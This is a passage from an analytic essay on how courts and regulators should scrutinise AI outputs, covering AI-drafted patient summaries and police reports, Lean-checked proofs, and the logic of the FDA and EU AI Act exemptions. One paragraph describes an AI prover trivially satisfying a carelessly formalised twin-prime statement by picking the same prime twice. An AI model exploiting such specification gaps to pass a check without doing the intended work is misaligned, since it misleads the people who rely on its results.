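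Lin and colleagues' program offers a partial remedy, since it screens a summary in under 20 seconds for at most 13 cents. But it learned what matters from doctors' past summaries, so it will tend to miss whatever they habitually left out. One doctor in Kahl and colleagues' study suspected this kind of bias when a summary omitted a woman's premenstrual disorder, although her medication for it had changed.

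The result of the influence test depends on how the doctor uses the summary. If she uses it to find things in the notes, she can still form her own view, but if she reads nothing else, she has let the model choose her evidence. The human-counterfactual test is simpler to apply, because deciding which of a patient's problems matter is a doctor's work.

### A police report drafted from body-camera audio

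Some American police forces use software such as Axon's Draft One to draft incident reports. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in gaps, edits the text and signs it.

The officer's signature changes the result of two tests. Once she adopts the report, it is her claim, and hearsay law treats it as a person's statement. A judge who imagines a person saying the same thing would naturally picture the officer, who can describe what she saw and heard without being an expert. The report would pass both tests under the ordinary rules.

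A test of discretion would not, because if the recording has two men shouting, the model has to choose whether to write that one of them "became aggressive" or that they argued. Audio also can't show who stepped forward first. An officer who reads a fluent account before writing her own may accept the model's wording and later remember the incident that way. The report then influences whether prosecutors file charges, and often whether the defendant pleads guilty.

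Requiring an officer to sign an AI-drafted report can catch some errors but not others. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up background dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog*. Any officer would notice that before signing. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, described an otherwise convincing report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. That mistake is more dangerous because a tired officer could easily miss it. The prosecutors told police in 2024 that they would not accept narratives written with AI.

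Those anecdotes give no error rate. The best-known controlled evaluation, by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues (2024), measured speed, not accuracy. In a randomised trial at a New Hampshire police department, officers with the software finished their reports no faster than officers without it. An evaluation of accuracy would have to compare the drafts and the signed reports with the video, sentence by sentence, and also look for important events the reports omit.

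California's Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed in October 2025, makes such a comparison easier. Since January 2026, a police report written wholly or partly with AI has had to carry a notice of this on each page or in its text, name the program, and bear the officer's signature confirming that she has reviewed it and the facts are true. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it drew on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had found in 2025 that Draft One was designed not to save its original drafts.

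This law applies to any use of AI in the report, but its duties are fairly light. It doesn't require anyone to show that the software is accurate. The notice alone probably achieves little, particularly if every report from a force carries it. The stored draft is more useful, because a defence lawyer can use it to see whether "aggressive" was the officer's word or the model's.

Reviewability depends on who is reviewing. The officer was there and can replay the video. A prosecutor with 60 files may read only the report, and a defendant can check it only if he gets the recording and the draft.

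### A proof that a computer has checked

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A machine-checked proof is also easier to check than to find. An AI system may try millions of approaches to a theorem, for reasons nobody can follow, and then write out its proof in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's core, a relatively small program, accepts or rejects the proof by checking whether each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules.

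The tests give different results because one machine makes the judgments and another verifies the result. Tests applied to the AI system call for heavy scrutiny, because it has great freedom in its search, it is opaque, and a person who announced the same theorem would be speaking as an expert. The checker follows a fixed, agreed procedure, so tests applied to it class its verdict as an instrument reading.

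Here scrutiny should focus on the proof itself. It doesn't matter whether the AI system reasoned well, copied an idea or got lucky, because a bad proof would fail the check. The other cases have no equivalent check. No program can confirm that a likelihood ratio of 3.2 million is correct or that a summary omits nothing important, so courts and regulators have to examine how the tool works and how it has performed on known examples.

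People still need to check mainly that the formal statement matches the claim they meant to prove. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A careless formal version might require only that, for every number N, there are primes *p* and *q* above N that differ by at most two. The AI system can prove this immediately by choosing the same prime for *p* and *q*, since their difference is then zero. Lean will correctly accept the proof, even though it makes no progress on the original problem.

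Something similar happened in November 2025, when Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 on a widely used list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Lean accepted the proof. Mathematicians then noticed that Erdős had omitted a key condition in some of the papers where he posed the problem, and that without it, the problem follows quickly from a known result. Aristotle had correctly proved this version, but the version that includes the condition is harder.

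A reviewer also has to read the definitions behind the statement, because a theorem about "safe" programs is useful only if it defines "safe" well. Lean's conventions can mislead a newcomer. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers. The reviewer should also confirm that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, which Lean can list. For a short statement, all this may take an expert an afternoon, however long the proof is.

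The stakes depend on the theorem. An error in the statement of a theorem about prime numbers may embarrass someone. If a manufacturer proves that a lift's control program never opens the doors between floors, an error in the theorem's statement could kill someone. So could a faulty door sensor, because the proof applies only if the sensor works.

### The verdicts side by side

In the table, "yes" means that the test calls for heightened scrutiny.

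| Test | Phone copy | Key contacts | DNA mixture | Patient summary | Police report | Checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a claim | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, once signed | Yes |
| Expert if a person said it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside the exemptions for simple, familiar or non-AI tools | No | Yes | Disputable | Yes | Yes | Search yes, checker no |
| Discretion | No | Yes | Yes, partly the expert's | Yes | Yes | Search yes, checker no |
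| Material influence | Yes | Depends on use | Yes | Depends on the reader | Yes | Yes |
| User can't check it | No | For people overlooked | Yes | For omissions | For later readers | For the statement only |
| Serious harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the theorem |

The phone copy passes the first two tests because the copying software adds nothing of its own to the messages. The police report also passes them, because the officer adopts what the drafting software added, which is a good deal, as her own when she signs the report.

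### Exempt if every condition holds, or if any one does

Regimes seldom rely on a single test, so they need a rule for combining them. American device law requires decision support software to meet all four of its criteria (C1 to C4), while the AI Act asks for only one of its four conditions (P1 to P4):

- US device law: exempt if C1 **and** C2 **and** C3 **and** C4
- AI Act, for a listed use: exempt if (P1 **or** P2 **or** P3 **or** P4) **and** no profiling

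The choice between "and" and "or" affects how mistakes combine. Suppose a dangerous tool meets none of four conditions for exemption, but its maker has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it meets any given one. If the mistakes are independent, an "any" rule gives the tool about a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of being exempted. Under an "all" rule, the maker would have to make all four mistakes, and the chance of that is one in 10,000.

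The figures reverse for a harmless tool that meets all four conditions. If its maker has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that any given condition fails, an "all" rule brings the tool under oversight about 34 percent of the time, and an "any" rule almost never does. In practice, a careless maker is likely to get several conditions wrong at once, so the differences are smaller. These differences still help explain why the European Commission reads its four conditions so narrowly and why the Act needs an override for profiling.

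The patient summary shows how much the content of the conditions matters too. Under the American rule, a program that summarises written notes for doctors can meet the first three criteria fairly easily. Links to the notes would probably satisfy the FDA on the fourth, reviewability, even though they don't show what the summary leaves out. If the program also interprets a raw heart trace, or the hospital's supplier offers the same advice to patients, the program fails one criterion and becomes a device, even if it meets the others.

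The AI Act's four conditions for exemption apply only to uses on its list, which includes sorting emergency patients by urgency. If a hospital uses the summaries for that, three of the conditions don't fit. Choosing which facts to show is more than a narrow procedural task, there is no finished human work to improve, and the program doesn't compare past decisions. The maker's best argument is the fourth, that summarising is a preparatory task. That would probably fail under the Commission's draft guidelines, which deny the exemption to a visa system that hides documents. But a maker that persuaded itself on this one point would not have to show that nurses could catch the omissions. The only remaining obstacle would be the profiling override, which would apply if the model assessed the patient's health itself instead of repeating the notes.

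Drafting police reports is not itself on the AI Act's list, although evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation is. An ordinary drafting tool is therefore never tested against the four conditions. If lawmakers added report writing to the list, a program that polished an officer's finished report could qualify as improving completed human work. A program that wrote the report from audio could not, because the officer would not have written anything yet.

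Suppose a legislature copied the American structure for police software, exempting a program only if it analyses no raw signals, displays information about the case, supports a trained officer, and lets her check the basis for its output. Draft One would fail the first criterion because it starts from audio, even though the officer can replay the recording. A company could respond by selling the transcription program separately. The drafting program would then work only from text and might meet all four criteria, while producing the same report. The FDA's rules already allow something like this for radiology reports. Judging linked programs together, as the Commission's draft guidelines do, would probably close the loophole.

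Proposed Rule 707 combines its conditions in a third way. *Scrutiny* applies only if all of them are met, so a party can avoid the rule by showing that one is not. For the list of key contacts, a prosecutor could call an expert, and Rule 702 would then apply instead. For the police report, the prosecutor would only have to show that an officer testifying as a lay witness could have said the same thing.
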